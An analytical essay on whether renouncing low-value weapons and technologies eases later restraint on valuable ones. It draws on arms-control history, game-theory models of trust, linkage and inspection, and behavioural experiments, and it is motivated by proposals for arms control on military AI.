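# Whether giving up low-value technologies makes it easier to give up valuable ones

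## What counts as cheap restraint, and what it is said to build

Technological restraint is a decision by a state or company to hold back from developing, deploying or using a technology that it could pursue. Alone and by treaty, governments have renounced technologies such as exploding bullets, poison gas, blinding lasers and nuclear weapons on the seabed. Many of the technologies they renounced were worth little to them. Some scholars of arms control think each of these easy cases leaves behind habits and institutions that later help to restrain technologies of great value. Others think states gave up what they did not want, and that doing so does not make later restraint easier. The dispute now has practical importance because of advanced AI. Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, advise governments to start with the "low-hanging fruit" of military AI and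 build from there.

### Value at the time of the decision

Restraint is cheap when a party forgoes a technology from which it expects to gain little, and costly when it expects to gain much. Both definitions rest on what the party believed when it decided, because in hindsight an unused weapon comes to look like one that nobody wanted. In *Norms and Deterrence*, a study of why states have mostly left chemical and nuclear weapons unused, Price and Tannenwald warn against the circular reasoning in which historians infer that a weapon was useless because it wasn't used, then explain its non-use by its uselessness. People can make the same mistake about technologies that were never built. Matthijs Maas, a legal scholar, argues in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022) that when a state drops a promising project over its risks or on moral grounds, later observers tend to assume that the project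 could never have worked.

A technology's value can also change after it is banned, as happened with bombs dropped from balloons. At the Hague Peace Conference of 1899, governments agreed not to launch projectiles or explosives from balloons for five years. The American delegate, Captain Crozier, said balloons were too inaccurate to give the side using them any practical advantage. He proposed a time limit because he expected the technology to improve. By the second conference, in 1907, steerable airships had arrived and aeroplanes were developing fast. France, then the leading air power, opposed renewal. According to lagen.nu's background note *Hague Declaration (IV,1) prohibiting Projectiles from Balloons*, Britain and the United States were the only great powers to ratify the new declaration, and neither had much of a military air programme.

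In 2025 Ukraine, which never joined the declaration, sent balloons with satellite-guided triggers against Russian oil refineries, and that December its balloons carried attack drones as far as Moscow. Ted Richard, an American military lawyer who recounts this history in the Lieber Institute's *Modern Attack Balloons and the 1907 Hague Balloons Declaration* (2026), now urges the United States to withdraw from the treaty so that it can use such weapons freely. Whether a restraint is cheap therefore depends on who accepts it and when. In 1907 Britain gave up almost nothing by accepting the declaration, but France would have given up a good deal.

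### What might carry over

Carry-over occurs when something first built to help give up a low-value technology is later used to help give up a valuable one. Institutions, verification practices and taboos might carry over in this way.

An institution may be a secretariat with permanent staff, a forum that meets regularly, or just a legal form that later drafters can copy. Legal forms are the easiest to trace. Chas (2026), in *Against the laws of humanity*, holds that the 1899 prohibition on expanding bullets still matters because of the range of legal instruments that grew out of it. Later negotiators can also reuse methods of negotiation. Campaign groups had a central role in the talks on the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel landmines, and Erickson, in *Changing History*, credits these new participants and their diplomatic methods with easing later treaties on cluster munitions and arms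 transfers. But if cluster munitions were also worth little to the states that gave them up, then giving up one low-value weapon only made it easier to give up another, and the optimists still need a case in which states went on to give up a valuable one.

Parties to an agreement verify that others are keeping it through means such as inspections, satellites and declarations. Verification is hard to arrange between rivals because an inspector who can confirm that a state is complying may also see weaknesses that an enemy could exploit. Practice on something unimportant might teach both sides how much an inspector needs to see and how to hide the rest. But agreements to give up low-value technologies rarely provide this practice. The treaties on landmines and cluster munitions require openness about the destruction of stockpiles but no formal inspections, as Lamberth and Scharre point out,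 whereas the treaties on chemical weapons and nuclear proliferation do include inspections. States don't pay for inspectors when nobody has much reason to cheat, so inspection practice probably comes mostly from agreements that already require the parties to give up something of value.

A taboo is a shared sense that using or having something is wrong, regardless of whether it is useful. Tannenwald's *Stigmatizing the Bomb* describes how stigma spread to every kind of nuclear weapon, until battlefield uses that some American officials had once thought plausible became practically unthinkable. A taboo can begin casually. Delegates in 1899 accepted a ban on shells filled with asphyxiating gas largely because they thought it unimportant. Price and Tannenwald argue that the gas bans of the 1920s would probably have failed if diplomats had been unable to present them as restatements of that earlier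 promise.

In *Too brutal for war*, Allison, Herzog and Sukin (2026) found that people react to the kind of weapon as well as to its effects. They showed 1,046 American adults pairs of hypothetical US strikes on a Chinese or Russian munitions factory, randomly varying the weapon, the odds of success and the number of deaths. Deaths mattered most, but with deaths and odds held constant, respondents still preferred cyber attacks to conventional strikes and conventional strikes to cluster munitions, and ranked chemical, biological and nuclear weapons last. When a nuclear strike had better odds than the alternative, 76 per cent still chose the alternative. So people have an aversion that calculation does not explain, at least among members of an online panel answering a hypothetical question. The experiment did not examine whether aversion to one weapon spreads to another, which carry-over depends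 on.

### Four ways it can turn out

Giving up a low-value technology can make it easier to give up a valuable one later, or it can have no effect on that later choice. It can also make people less willing to take the larger step. And it can make whatever is still allowed look more acceptable.

Crowding out is difficult to show from history because we would need to know what people would have done without the small step. The Mediterranean Plan, an international scheme against sea pollution, is a suggestive case. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, report that its members reached consensus by removing any meaningful limit on dumping, after which pollution rose. The shallow agreement did not grow into a deep one, but no one knows whether it displaced a better one.

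There is more direct evidence that banning one weapon can make others seem more acceptable. Price and Tannenwald call these "permissive effects" and give an example from the 1991 Gulf War, when American officials said they did not need nuclear weapons because conventional arms could do equivalent damage without the moral drawbacks. Coalition forces used fuel-air explosives, whose blast military officials compared to that of a small nuclear weapon. In Just Security's *To Ban New Weapons or Regulate Their Use?*, a law professor makes a similar objection to the ban on blinding lasers, which is that international law forbids a laser designed to blind a soldier but permits one that burns him to death. Cooper (2011) takes the argument furthest in *Humanitarian Arms Control and Processes of Securitization*, contending that the campaigns against landmines and cluster munitions succeeded because they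 suited the language governments were already using to justify modern high-tech weapons, and that governments meanwhile came to treat the trade in major conventional arms as less of a security problem.

One agreement can have more than one of these results. The landmine treaty may have made it easier to ban cluster munitions and, in the same years, made precision bombs seem humane.

### The two positions

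The hopeful position rests on arms control being path dependent, meaning that earlier agreements shape which later ones are possible. Lamberth and Scharre, writing for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, cite the chemical and biological weapons bans, which descend from ancient rules against poison, and the US–Soviet agreement on strategic weapons that led to others. They also argue that agreements take sustained effort. The leading military powers met more than fifteen times between 1868 and 1938 to discuss limits on new weapons, with modest results, so governments that wait for the important case before they start talking will start late. A weapon is also easier to ban before armed forces have come to rely on it. For AI, they propose a small first agreement on how uncrewed vessels should behave near one another, based on the US–Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement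 of 1972. This would be a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step that informs a rival but limits no capability.

Campaigners have drawn bolder conclusions from similar history. Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption* presents the ban on blinding lasers as a model for banning weapons that choose and attack targets without meaningful human control. Crootof (2015), in *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent*, replied that the comparison leaves out crucial differences between the two technologies.

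Her doubt is about one analogy, but Downs and colleagues make a general argument for scepticism. They were answering a group of scholars, among them Abram Chayes, Antonia Chayes and Oran Young, who had found that states mostly comply with their treaties and that punishment has little to do with it. The group concluded that future cooperation should rely on consultation, technical help and openness. Downs and colleagues accepted the finding but rejected this conclusion, arguing that states comply because most treaties are shallow, meaning that they require little change from what states would have done anyway. For example, most of the emissions cuts credited to the Montreal Protocol, which covers chemicals that damage the ozone layer, came before states had ratified it. Deeper agreements bring greater temptation, which is what a party gains at once by breaking the agreement while the others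 keep it. In the formal models, temptation grows faster than the benefits of cooperating, so compliance with a shallow treaty is no guide to compliance with a deep one.

They explain the error with a story about school orchestras. A school board member wants to know whether cutting the music budget has done harm. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, where rehearsals have fallen by 75 per cent, and fifteen in a rival district that has cut nothing. The orchestras make about the same small number of mistakes, so she concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. But she has not checked what the orchestras were playing. Orchestras that rehearse less can avoid mistakes by playing easier music, such as Haydn instead of Mahler.

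Governments seldom spend years negotiating a treaty that they expect the parties to break. They mostly sign agreements they already expect to keep, and because of this selection effect, a high rate of compliance may mean only that they promised little. Evidence from violations should be less distorted. The naval limits agreed in Washington after the First World War, which Downs and colleagues count as the most ambitious arms control of all, also had the worst record of cheating. Japan and Italy each built a cruiser a fifth larger than it had announced.

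Selection also works in the other direction, which sceptics mention less often. A technology that nobody built may leave little record, whereas failed arms control leaves wars and arsenals. The Verfassungsblog essay counts between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states undertook or considered, most of which they abandoned. It also lists radiological "death dust" and a ten-gigaton bomb among the projects that governments dropped. Some of these looked valuable to people at the time. A tally of famous treaties will miss many such cases, and so may understate how often states forgo things they might have wanted.

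The two positions are closer than their conclusions suggest. Lamberth and Scharre concede that arms control succeeds most often with weapons that are not especially valuable. Downs and colleagues allow that cooperation may begin with agreements that need little enforcement, but argue that continued progress needs something more. World trade rules are their best example. Under the old General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, a country that had lost a dispute could veto the ruling against it. When governments agreed to much deeper cuts in trade barriers in the 1990s, they also made rulings and retaliation almost automatic. This could suggest that the earlier cooperation helped, since the forum and its dispute panels already existed and could be strengthened, or that the deeper cuts depended on the stronger enforcement. The remaining disagreement is about whether anything built while temptation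 was low is still useful once temptation is high.

### A test for the cases

A historical case can help to settle this only if it gets past four questions.

1. Did the cheap step come first?
2. Did the parties later use something from it, such as a text, an office, an inspection method or an established sense of wrong?
3. Did the later restraint cost them something, by their own estimate at the time?
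4. Would the later restraint probably have happened anyway?

The balloon declaration passes the first two but fails the third. It did have some effect on later law. When the attempt at a permanent ban on air bombardment failed in 1907, delegates added the words "by any means whatsoever" to the existing rule against bombarding undefended towns. But France had proposed that wording, and it left the air powers free to bomb any defended place.

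The fourth question is the hardest to answer because it depends on what would have happened otherwise. Downs and colleagues suggest two rough baselines, conditions when the parties signed and the trend in the years just before. Either can mislead when the politics change. The nuclear cuts at the end of the Cold War look deep compared with the Soviet Union's earlier rate of production, but the government that had set that rate was collapsing. Other evidence can help, such as what officials wrote in private before they signed, or how a comparable state behaved without the earlier agreement.

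## What game theory says about starting with small stakes

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can help identify when giving up a low-value technology could make it easier to give up a valuable one. In several of its models, researchers can remove a small first step and work out what the players would do without it. Historians cannot do the same with the early treaties of the Cold War. The models rest on assumptions about what the parties want, however, and a government may want something else.

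### Schelling's small bargains

The economist Thomas Schelling gave the classic argument for starting small in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956). He imagined two parties who each agree to send a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does the same. Whoever pays second has a reason to keep the money, and because both can see this, neither wants to go first. Schelling proposed that they take turns giving ten thousand dollars at a time. If one party stops, the other has lost only ten thousand dollars, and the one that stopped loses the rest of the exchange. The essay later became a chapter of Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), which fundamentally influenced the development of game theory, according to Myerson (2009) in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*.

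A selfish party will not make the last payment, because nothing follows it. A partner who foresees this has less reason to make the payment before it, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier payment, back to the first. The scheme therefore works only if the exchange has no known end, or if each party thinks the other might value honesty for its own sake. The later models make one of these two assumptions.

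Schelling also gave advice that comes closer to the idea of giving up low-value technologies first. Before rivals negotiate a major issue, he thought, they may need to practice on minor ones, so that each can show the other that it understands the long-term value of good faith. A record of small bargains also makes it easier for a government to propose a large one without looking too eager. He worried that rivals might run out of minor issues. If East and West settled everything except the final disposition of territory and armaments, they might have no way to open talks on that.

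Breaking up the gift differs from practising on minor issues, though people often cite Schelling for both at once. Each instalment of the gift delivers part of what the parties care about, so less remains to be given. Banning an unimportant weapon does not reduce the stock of the important one. Businesses that start small usually start with part of the real transaction. *Starting Small in an Unfamiliar Environment* (Rauch and Watson, 1999) modelled buyers who place a trial order with a firm in a developing country to find out whether it could carry out a large project. The trial is informative because the same firm does the same sort of work. Two states that cut their missile forces by a tenth each year are doing something similar, unlike two states that give up balloons in the hope of one day giving up bombers.

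Small steps can also wear a restraint away. Schelling pointed out that when the only threatened punishment is a large one, an aggressor can advance in steps too small to trigger it. He proposed dividing the punishment into small steps too, for instance by cutting foreign aid a little for each small misuse of it, because people will believe a threat if carrying it out would do little harm to whoever makes it.

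### Learning whether a rival can be trusted

A government may not know whether its rival would keep an agreement or exploit it. The economist Joel Watson modelled partners with this uncertainty, who choose together how much to put at stake and then decide separately, over time, whether to cooperate or betray. *Starting Small and Commitment* finds that the best arrangements generally begin with low stakes that grow. It quickly becomes clear which partners are honest, and two honest partners can reach cooperation however pessimistic they were at the start. This sorting is slower under the strict conditions on renegotiation in Watson's earlier paper, *Starting small and renegotiation* (1999).

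Low stakes help in these models because they can tempt a bad partner to cheat early, when cheating does little damage. Watson gave arms reduction treaties as an example. Countries rarely make a huge agreement at once, because a country that followed through while the other cheated would face disaster. Instead, they begin with a few issues and add more. But a bad partner who expects the stakes to rise may behave well until they do.

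Some arithmetic shows how much this matters. Suppose a government thinks there is an even chance that its rival is trustworthy, so its trust is 0.5. A trustworthy rival always restrains itself. An exploiter does so with probability q, when it sees an advantage in looking trustworthy. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, trust after the rival restrains itself is

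0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5q) = 1 / (1 + q).

An exploiter gives up almost nothing by renouncing a worthless weapon. If 95 per cent of exploiters would do so, renunciation raises trust only from 0.5 to 0.51. If the weapon is valuable and only 20 per cent of exploiters would give it up, trust rises to 0.83.

Repeating worthless bans does little to build trust. If exploiters decided independently each time, it would take about 32 worthless bans to raise trust as much as the single valuable one. In practice the decisions are not independent. An exploiter that is biding its time will sign all 32, so its rival learns no more from the whole series than from the first ban.

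A refusal is much more informative because trustworthy rivals always restrain themselves in this example, so a rival that won't give up even a worthless weapon must be an exploiter. Proposing restraint on a low-value weapon can therefore expose a state that is openly hostile or too disorganised to hide its aims, but it does little to identify a patient exploiter.

The political scientist Andrew Kydd worked out how large the first step needs to be. His *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000) shows that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to run risks for mutual cooperation. He was answering offensive realists, who hold that states must assume the worst about each other. They think a conciliatory step is either so safe that a hostile state will copy it or so risky that a peaceful state won't take it.

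In *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, Yoder and Haynes (2020) set out a simple version of Kydd's model. Two states meet twice, and each time both choose whether to cooperate. Each gets 0 if neither cooperates, and a state that cooperates alone gets −1. A peaceful state gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if it exploits the other. A hostile state gets 1 if both cooperate and 2 if it exploits the other. Payoffs in the first meeting are multiplied by a weight, s, which is small if the first issue is minor.

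Let t be the probability each state assigns to the other being peaceful, and suppose t is below one half, so that peaceful states would not cooperate without some reassurance. In the first meeting, a hostile state that cooperates does worse by s whatever the other does, but it has a chance t of meeting a peaceful state that will trust it next time, which it can then exploit for a gain of 2. So hostile states stop pretending to be peaceful once s is more than 2t. A peaceful state that cooperates does better by s if the other is peaceful and worse by s if it is hostile, and it also has a chance t of gaining 2 later. It is willing to cooperate as long as s is no more than 2t/(1 − 2t).

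Between these limits only peaceful states cooperate, so one cooperative act removes all doubt that a state is peaceful. When t is 0.2, the first issue has to be worth between 40 and 67 per cent as much as the second. Yoder and Haynes likewise say the stakes must be "low – but not too low". Kydd answers the offensive realists by showing that such a range exists at every level of trust, though less trust calls for a smaller first step.

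Most low-value restraints are too small to separate peaceful states from hostile ones. A first step worth a hundredth of the main agreement would do so only if each side thought the other had about a 0.5% chance of being peaceful. If they trust each other more than that, hostile states have a reason to copy the gesture. When trust is still low, only some of them copy it, so cooperation is weak evidence of good intentions. When trust is already high, all of them copy it, and peaceful states learn nothing, though they would have gone on to cooperate anyway.

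A different model leads to a similar conclusion. *Building rational cooperation* (Andreoni and Samuelson, 2006) models people who play a prisoner's dilemma twice. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player earns more by cheating, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both cheat. Some players in this model care about more than money, and each player prefers to cooperate when the probability that their partner will cooperate is above their own threshold. The total at stake is fixed but can be divided differently between the two rounds. Players earn the most when the second round is worth one and a half to two times as much as the first.

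Moving more of the stakes into the second round makes first-round cooperation more common but less informative. *Building rational cooperation on their own*, by Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson, explains that more uncooperative players cooperate at the start so that they will be trusted later, and that the temptation to defect in the second round also grows. In this model, a first round with nothing at stake has no effect, and the players behave in the second as if they had never met.

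In all these models, the parties can adjust the size of the first step. Governments, however, have to choose among the technologies that exist, and there may be none worth half as much as the one they want to restrain. The better reading of Watson and Kydd is that rivals should look for a first agreement in which an exploiter would lose something noticeable, or divide the main issue as Schelling divided the gift.

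### Temptation when the rival is already known

Trust of this kind matters when some states would prefer to cooperate even if they could get away with cheating. In many disputes over weapons, there may be no such states. Agreements can still last if the parties expect to keep dealing with each other and any state that cheats loses the others' future cooperation.

Call the payoff to a party R in each round when both restrain themselves and P when neither does. A party that cheats while the other complies gets T for that round, so its temptation is T − R. After that the other side stops cooperating and both get P for good. Let d be the weight a party puts on the next round compared with this one, between 0 and 1. Restraint for ever is worth R/(1 − d), and cheating is worth T + dP/(1 − d). Restraint can therefore hold if

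T − R ≤ d/(1 − d) × (R − P).

The left side is the temptation, and the right side is the value today of the cooperation that a cheat would lose.

If R = 3, P = 1 and d = 0.6, the cooperation lost by cheating is worth 1.5 × 2 = 3. When T is 3.5, cheating gains only 0.5 and the agreement holds. When T is 11, cheating gains 8 and the agreement fails, although both parties would benefit as much from it as from the first. It would hold only if they cared more about the future, with d at 0.8 or higher.

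In this model, complying with the easy agreement makes no difference to the hard one, because even a century of compliance wouldn't change any of the numbers that decide whether the hard one holds. This is the simplest form of Downs and colleagues' argument about shallow and deep treaties.

In a model of trade, two countries each charge a tariff of 100 per cent and consider cutting it by equal amounts. Each does better if both cut, but better still if only the other does. If one country cheats, the other suspends the agreement for a set number of periods. The threat of a two-period suspension is enough to support a cut of 5 per cent, but larger cuts need longer suspensions. The threat of permanent suspension supports a cut of at most 37.19 per cent, even when governments are patient, with a discount factor (d) of 0.95.

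So two countries that had managed 5 per cent could not reach 50 by building up confidence. They would also need an additional penalty for cheating, or less to gain from it. The exact limit depends on assumptions about how tariffs affect each country, so the figure can't be applied to weapons. But any model where temptation grows faster than the gains from cooperating will have a limit, and a long record of cooperation at 5 per cent does not change it.

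### Tying easy agreements to hard ones

Other agreements can provide additional penalties. If breaking the hard agreement also ends several easy ones, a party that cheats has more to lose. Downs and colleagues count such linkage as a form of enforcement and give the example of US-Soviet relations in the Kissinger years.

In 1990, the economists Douglas Bernheim and Michael Whinston analyzed cooperation between firms that compete in several markets at once. A firm that undercuts its rival in one market can expect retaliation in all of them, so if it cheats at all, it may as well cheat everywhere. It therefore weighs the total gain from cheating against the total loss. Competing in several markets makes no difference to cooperation if the firms and markets are all alike, because the gain and the loss grow in proportion. It helps if the loss from retaliation in some markets is more than enough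 to deter cheating there, because the excess can make up for a shortfall in others.

The same calculation applies to agreements between states. The table uses the payoffs above and adds a ban on a nearly worthless technology, for which R − P is 0.1 and T − R is 0.05.

| Agreement | Gain from cheating | Value of the cooperation lost | To spare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (T = 3.5) | 0.5 | 3 | 2.5 |
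| Hard (T = 11) | 8 | 3 | −5 |
| Ban on something worthless | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.1 |

The hard agreement falls short by 5. Two easy agreements have 5 to spare between them, so linking both to the hard one is just enough to sustain it. The worthless ban has only 0.1 to spare, so it would take fifty such bans to do the same. States keep both the easy agreement and the worthless ban without difficulty, so compliance alone doesn't distinguish them, but the parties would miss the easy agreement much more if they lost it. Linkage needs agreements that are valuable to keep and not very tempting to break, and a ban on a weapon that nobody wanted puts little value at risk.

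Linkage can also destroy an agreement that would have lasted by itself. If the parties tie only one easy agreement to the hard one, a party that cheats on both gains 8.5 and loses 6, so both agreements collapse. Schelling gave another reason to keep issues apart. If minor issues become too closely tied to the big one, a government that offers to discuss them will look eager to settle everything, and governments may lose the chance to practise on them.

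In the model, the cheat is afraid of losing the linked agreements, but in practice the victim may be the one who is afraid. National Institute for Public Policy (2026), in a paper highly critical of American arms control, complains that Washington tends to protect the negotiating process by overlooking violations and keeps observing agreements long after its opponents have stopped. If that is right, a large collection of agreements makes a government less willing to punish anyone. As Schelling argued about punishments that come only in a large size, a threat to tear up fifty treaties over one violation is hard to believe. Linked penalties are more credible if a government can withdraw benefits a few at a time.

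### Gray's paradox

The strategist Colin Gray took scepticism further in *House of Cards: Why Arms Control Must Fail* (1992). He argued that states need arms control when they might go to war with each other, but that the hostility that makes it necessary also makes it impossible. States that get on well enough to agree don't need it. The National Institute for Public Policy paper cites Gray's book and makes a similar case today, mocking the idea that hostile opponents will agree to limit the capabilities their political goals depend on.

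If Gray is right, parties only give up what they have little reason to keep, so doing so cannot lead them to give up anything more valuable. The easy agreement in the table is a counterexample in principle. The parties need it, because each would cheat if they met only once, and both are better off with it in every round. It holds because each values later rounds enough. Gray could answer that for weapons that matter, the temptation is always closer to 8 than to 0.5. That may often be true, but one would have to look at particular weapons and rivalries to find out.

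States can also want the same agreement for different reasons. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) distinguishes three aims that governments have in negotiations: disarmament, stability and advantage over the other side. The Nixon administration combined all three when it negotiated the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. A state seeking advantage can want an agreement with a rival it distrusts, as long as it thinks the terms will hold back the rival's strengths more than its own. The rival may believe the reverse.

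Relations between states can also change. Jane Vaynman, a political scientist, argues that uncertainty caused by domestic change, such as a new leader or social unrest, can make arms control between adversaries possible, according to the summary of her book in New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026). Such openings would be hard to explain if arms control were always impossible between hostile states and unnecessary between friendly ones.

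These replies make Gray's paradox a tendency with exceptions worth studying, but part of it still holds. Both sides must be willing in principle to make a deal before anyone can design an enforceable one, and Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* expresses doubt that the nuclear powers are willing at present. Even rivals who both want an agreement may hold out for better terms. They have more reason to do so when the agreement will last and a lot depends on it, so the patience that helps to enforce a restraint on a valuable technology can also delay it. Restraints on low-value technologies are quicker to negotiate partly because there is little to haggle over.

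### Inspection and the wish to wait

The discussion so far has assumed that cheating is always detected after one round. In practice, detecting it requires monitoring, and Coe and Vaynman (2020) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that the main obstacle to arms control is the difficulty of proving compliance without exposing weaknesses.

An agreement is possible only if one side can safely allow as much access as the other needs for reassurance. When the temptation to cheat is low, a little access is enough, and satellites or published declarations may do. Higher temptation calls for more access, because a small undetected violation is worth more to the cheat. But the amount of access that can be safely allowed stays the same, or falls if the valuable weapon is kept among other secrets. Success in giving up a low-value weapon therefore shows only that states can safely allow enough access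 when temptation is low. They may keep many such agreements and still be unable to allow the inspections that a more valuable weapon would require.

Negotiators have some choice over what inspectors check. Schelling noted that parties often have to write a bargain in terms of something they can observe, even if they care about something else. For example, the first US–Soviet agreement on strategic weapons froze the number of missile launchers but, as Downs and colleagues point out, did little to restrict improvements to the missiles. Limits on what is easy to count may therefore leave out much of what matters.

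Secrecy is one reason why states put off restraint, and uncertainty about the technology is another. In *The Opacity Trap* (2026), the political scientist Justin Key Canfil asks why states wait to govern new technologies. Perry World House (2026) cites the article for the observation that states want to keep their options open while they are still adopting a technology. In an earlier working paper, *Controlling Tomorrow*, Canfil argued that restraint in advance appeals only to unusually far-sighted states that suspect their lead will be short. He tested the argument on weather weapons, systems for launching weapons from the deep sea, and data since 1850 on agreements to restrain technologies in advance.

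This is a problem for the advice to ban weapons early, before armed forces depend on them, because a state can lose a lot by giving up a technology whose value is unknown. Suppose there is one chance in ten that the technology will prove decisive. A state that signs now gives up that chance, while one that waits and finds the technology useless can sign later and lose nothing. If many states reason like this, they will mostly ban technologies that have already disappointed them, so most successful bans will cover low-value technologies whether or not those bans make other bans easier.

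The incentive to wait is weaker for a state that expects rivals to catch up soon, because its lead will not last and a ban would also hold back those rivals. That gives governments a better reason to act early than the hope of building good habits, but it applies only if the leader sees the danger in time and its rivals don't expect to overtake it.

Perry World House, writing about military AI and nuclear weapons, thinks people often exaggerate how hard it is to reach agreements on fast-moving technology. Armed forces adopt new systems slowly, so an agreement made now would cover capabilities that will keep changing for years rather than months. Negotiators therefore have more time than the pace of invention suggests. But states are waiting to learn what the technology will be worth, and slow adoption does not show them that.

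### When an earlier agreement has paid for the inspectors

In all these models, an agreement can affect a later one by changing what the parties believe or what they stand to lose. The models leave out anything the parties might build, such as an inspectorate with laboratories, trained staff and legal rights of entry, which can outlast its original purpose. If states set up an inspectorate for an agreement on a low-value technology, a later agreement on a valuable one may become worthwhile, even if it would not have justified the expense of inspection on its own.

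Inspectors matter in the repeated game because they help the other side react to cheating sooner. Take an agreement of middling difficulty, with T = 5 and the other payoffs as before. If the other side notices after one round, the cheat gains 2 but loses cooperation worth 3, so the agreement holds. If it takes two rounds to notice, the cheat gains 2 in each round, worth 3.2 altogether. The lost cooperation starts later and is worth only 1.8, so the agreement fails. An inspectorate that cut the delay from two rounds to one would save this agreement. It could not save the agreement with T = 11, which fails even when cheating is noticed after one round.

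Now suppose that an inspectorate costs each party 6 to set up and little to run. The middling agreement gives each party an extra 2 per round, which with d = 0.6 is worth 5 in total. The parties would not build an inspectorate for that alone, but they would go ahead with the agreement if they already had one. An earlier agreement that required an inspectorate can therefore make a later one worthwhile, even if it taught the parties nothing about each other and adds no penalty for breaking the later one.

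But a ban worth 0.1 per round is worth only 0.25 in total, far less than the 6 that the inspectorate costs, so the money has to come from elsewhere. One rich member might pay because it expects to need the inspectorate later. Or the first agreement might require its members to give up little and offer them something valuable in return, such as trade or technical help, on condition that they accept inspection. The members would still be giving up a technology they had little use for, though the bargain as a whole would be worth a good deal to them.

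The equipment and skills must also suit the later task. A laboratory that can detect traces of nerve agent is no help in counting missiles, and inspectors trained to count missiles may not know how to examine a computer. Rights of entry are even harder to reuse, because a state that opened an unimportant factory has not agreed to open an important one. An existing inspectorate makes inspection easier, but it does not remove the limit Coe and Vaynman describe on how much a state can safely let others see, unless the inspectors have also learned to establish compliance while seeing less.

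## What experiments with people found

Formal models assume that players calculate without mistakes, but real people misjudge and imitate each other and fall into habits, so a small first step might affect them in ways the models leave out. Economists and psychologists have looked for such effects by paying volunteers to play simple games. The researchers randomly choose which volunteers begin with a small step, so if those volunteers later behave differently from the rest, the small step is the likely cause.

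### Games in which the stakes rise

The strongest evidence for starting small comes from *One Step at a Time* (2020), an experiment with 256 people in groups of four. In each period, everyone chose whether to contribute a set stake or nothing, and contributing paid off only if all four contributed. The stake was high from the beginning in some groups, jumped from low to high after a few periods in others, and rose gradually to the same level in a third set. At the end, the gradual groups succeeded at the high stake 61.1 per cent of the time, compared with 33.3 per cent for the groups with a sudden jump and 16.7 per cent for those that started high.

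The advantage faded once the experimenters moved people into new groups. Subjects had apparently learned what to expect from particular partners rather than becoming more cooperative in general. The sums were also tiny, about three dollars a person. Asher, Nikolov and Ye (2015) entered the experiment in a public registry five years after the sessions, so the registration can't show that they chose their analysis before they saw the data.

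A bigger problem with applying the result to weapons is that nobody in this game could gain by cheating. If the other three players contributed, the fourth did best by contributing too, so the only reason to hold back was fear that another player would too. Rival states are in that position only if each would rather do without the weapon as long as the others do.

The same is true of an experiment in which the group grew and the stakes stayed the same. In Weber (2006), *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups*, each player picked a number from 1 to 7, and pay depended on that number and on the lowest number in the group. Everyone earned 90 cents if all chose 7 and 30 cents if all chose 1. Someone who chose 7 while another player chose 1 lost 30 cents. In earlier experiments, pairs usually settled on 7, while large groups fell to 1, as did all five of Weber's ordinary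 twelve-person groups.

Weber then built groups of twelve out of pairs, nearly always adding one person at a time. In nine of these groups, the newcomers had seen the results of every earlier round. Five of the nine were still doing better than the minimum at full size, and in three of those everyone was still choosing 7. In three more groups, the newcomers knew nothing about earlier rounds, and all three groups had fallen to 1 by the time they had eight members. The evidence is thin because there were so few groups. If each group counts as one observation, a gap as large as the one between the nine informed groups and the five ordinary ones would occur by chance nearly one time in ten.

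The experiment is relevant to treaties that a few states begin and others join later. It suggests that latecomers need to know how earlier members acted, but that knowing this can also do harm. In one of the groups that failed, the lowest choice dropped by one as new people joined. Members came to expect the drop and lowered their own choices in advance.

### When cheating pays

In *Building trust*, Kartal, Müller and Tremewan (2021) ran an experiment in which one player was also tempted to exploit the other. The 684 students, in Vienna and Konstanz, played in pairs. In each round, the sender chose no, low, medium or full trust. If the sender trusted the receiver, the receiver either returned the trust, which left both better off, or kept more at the sender's expense. In the basic version, a sender who chose no trust got 24 points. Low trust earned the sender 32 points if the receiver returned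 it and 20 if not, while full trust earned 56 or nothing. By not returning the trust, the receiver gained an extra 20 points at low trust and 38 at full trust. After each round, the pair had a three-in-four chance of playing another, so pairs played four rounds on average.

Receivers were less likely to reciprocate trust when more was at stake. When senders opened with low trust, 59 per cent of the human receivers reciprocated, but only 24 per cent reciprocated full trust. Many receivers explained afterwards that they had reciprocated low trust in the hope that the sender would trust them more next time, which is how patient exploiters behave in the formal models.

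To test whether the smaller options helped, the researchers also ran every version of the game without any options between no trust and full trust. The table gives the share of possible joint gains that pairs achieved, where 0 means no better than never trusting and 1 means full cooperation throughout.

| Version of the game | Trust can grow in steps | All or nothing | Statistically clear difference? |
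|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 0.33 | 0.46 | Yes, steps did worse |
| Betrayal costs the sender more | 0.27 | 0.31 | No |
| Cooperation earns the sender less | 0.38 | 0.38 | No |
| Cooperation earns the sender less, and three of eight receivers always cheat | 0.13 | 0.01 | Yes, steps did better |

In the last version, computers played the three receivers who always cheated. Most senders who could only choose full trust or none refused to trust anyone, while letting senders build trust in small steps preserved some cooperation. But the computers cheated even on low trust, so a small test exposed them at once. It would not expose someone who honoured low trust and waited to cheat until the sender trusted them more. In the basic version, most senders risked full trust when they had no smaller option, and enough receivers honoured it to make the risk worthwhile. Senders who could test their partners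 first did so, and both sides lost the gains they would have made in the meantime.

Small steps can be the sender's best choice even when they reduce total earnings. In the games that allowed small steps, senders who began low and raised their trust after their partners behaved well earned more than those who began with full trust. A cautious government might reasonably do the same. But the students' caution was worthwhile only when untrustworthy partners were common.

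*One Step at a Time* reports that Andreoni and Samuelson also tested their two-round prisoner's dilemma on real players, and that cooperation was low when the stake was high. Kartal and colleagues cite an experiment with employers and workers that supports the same conclusion. The relationships had a known end, and the successful ones began with high wages and high effort rather than building up to them.

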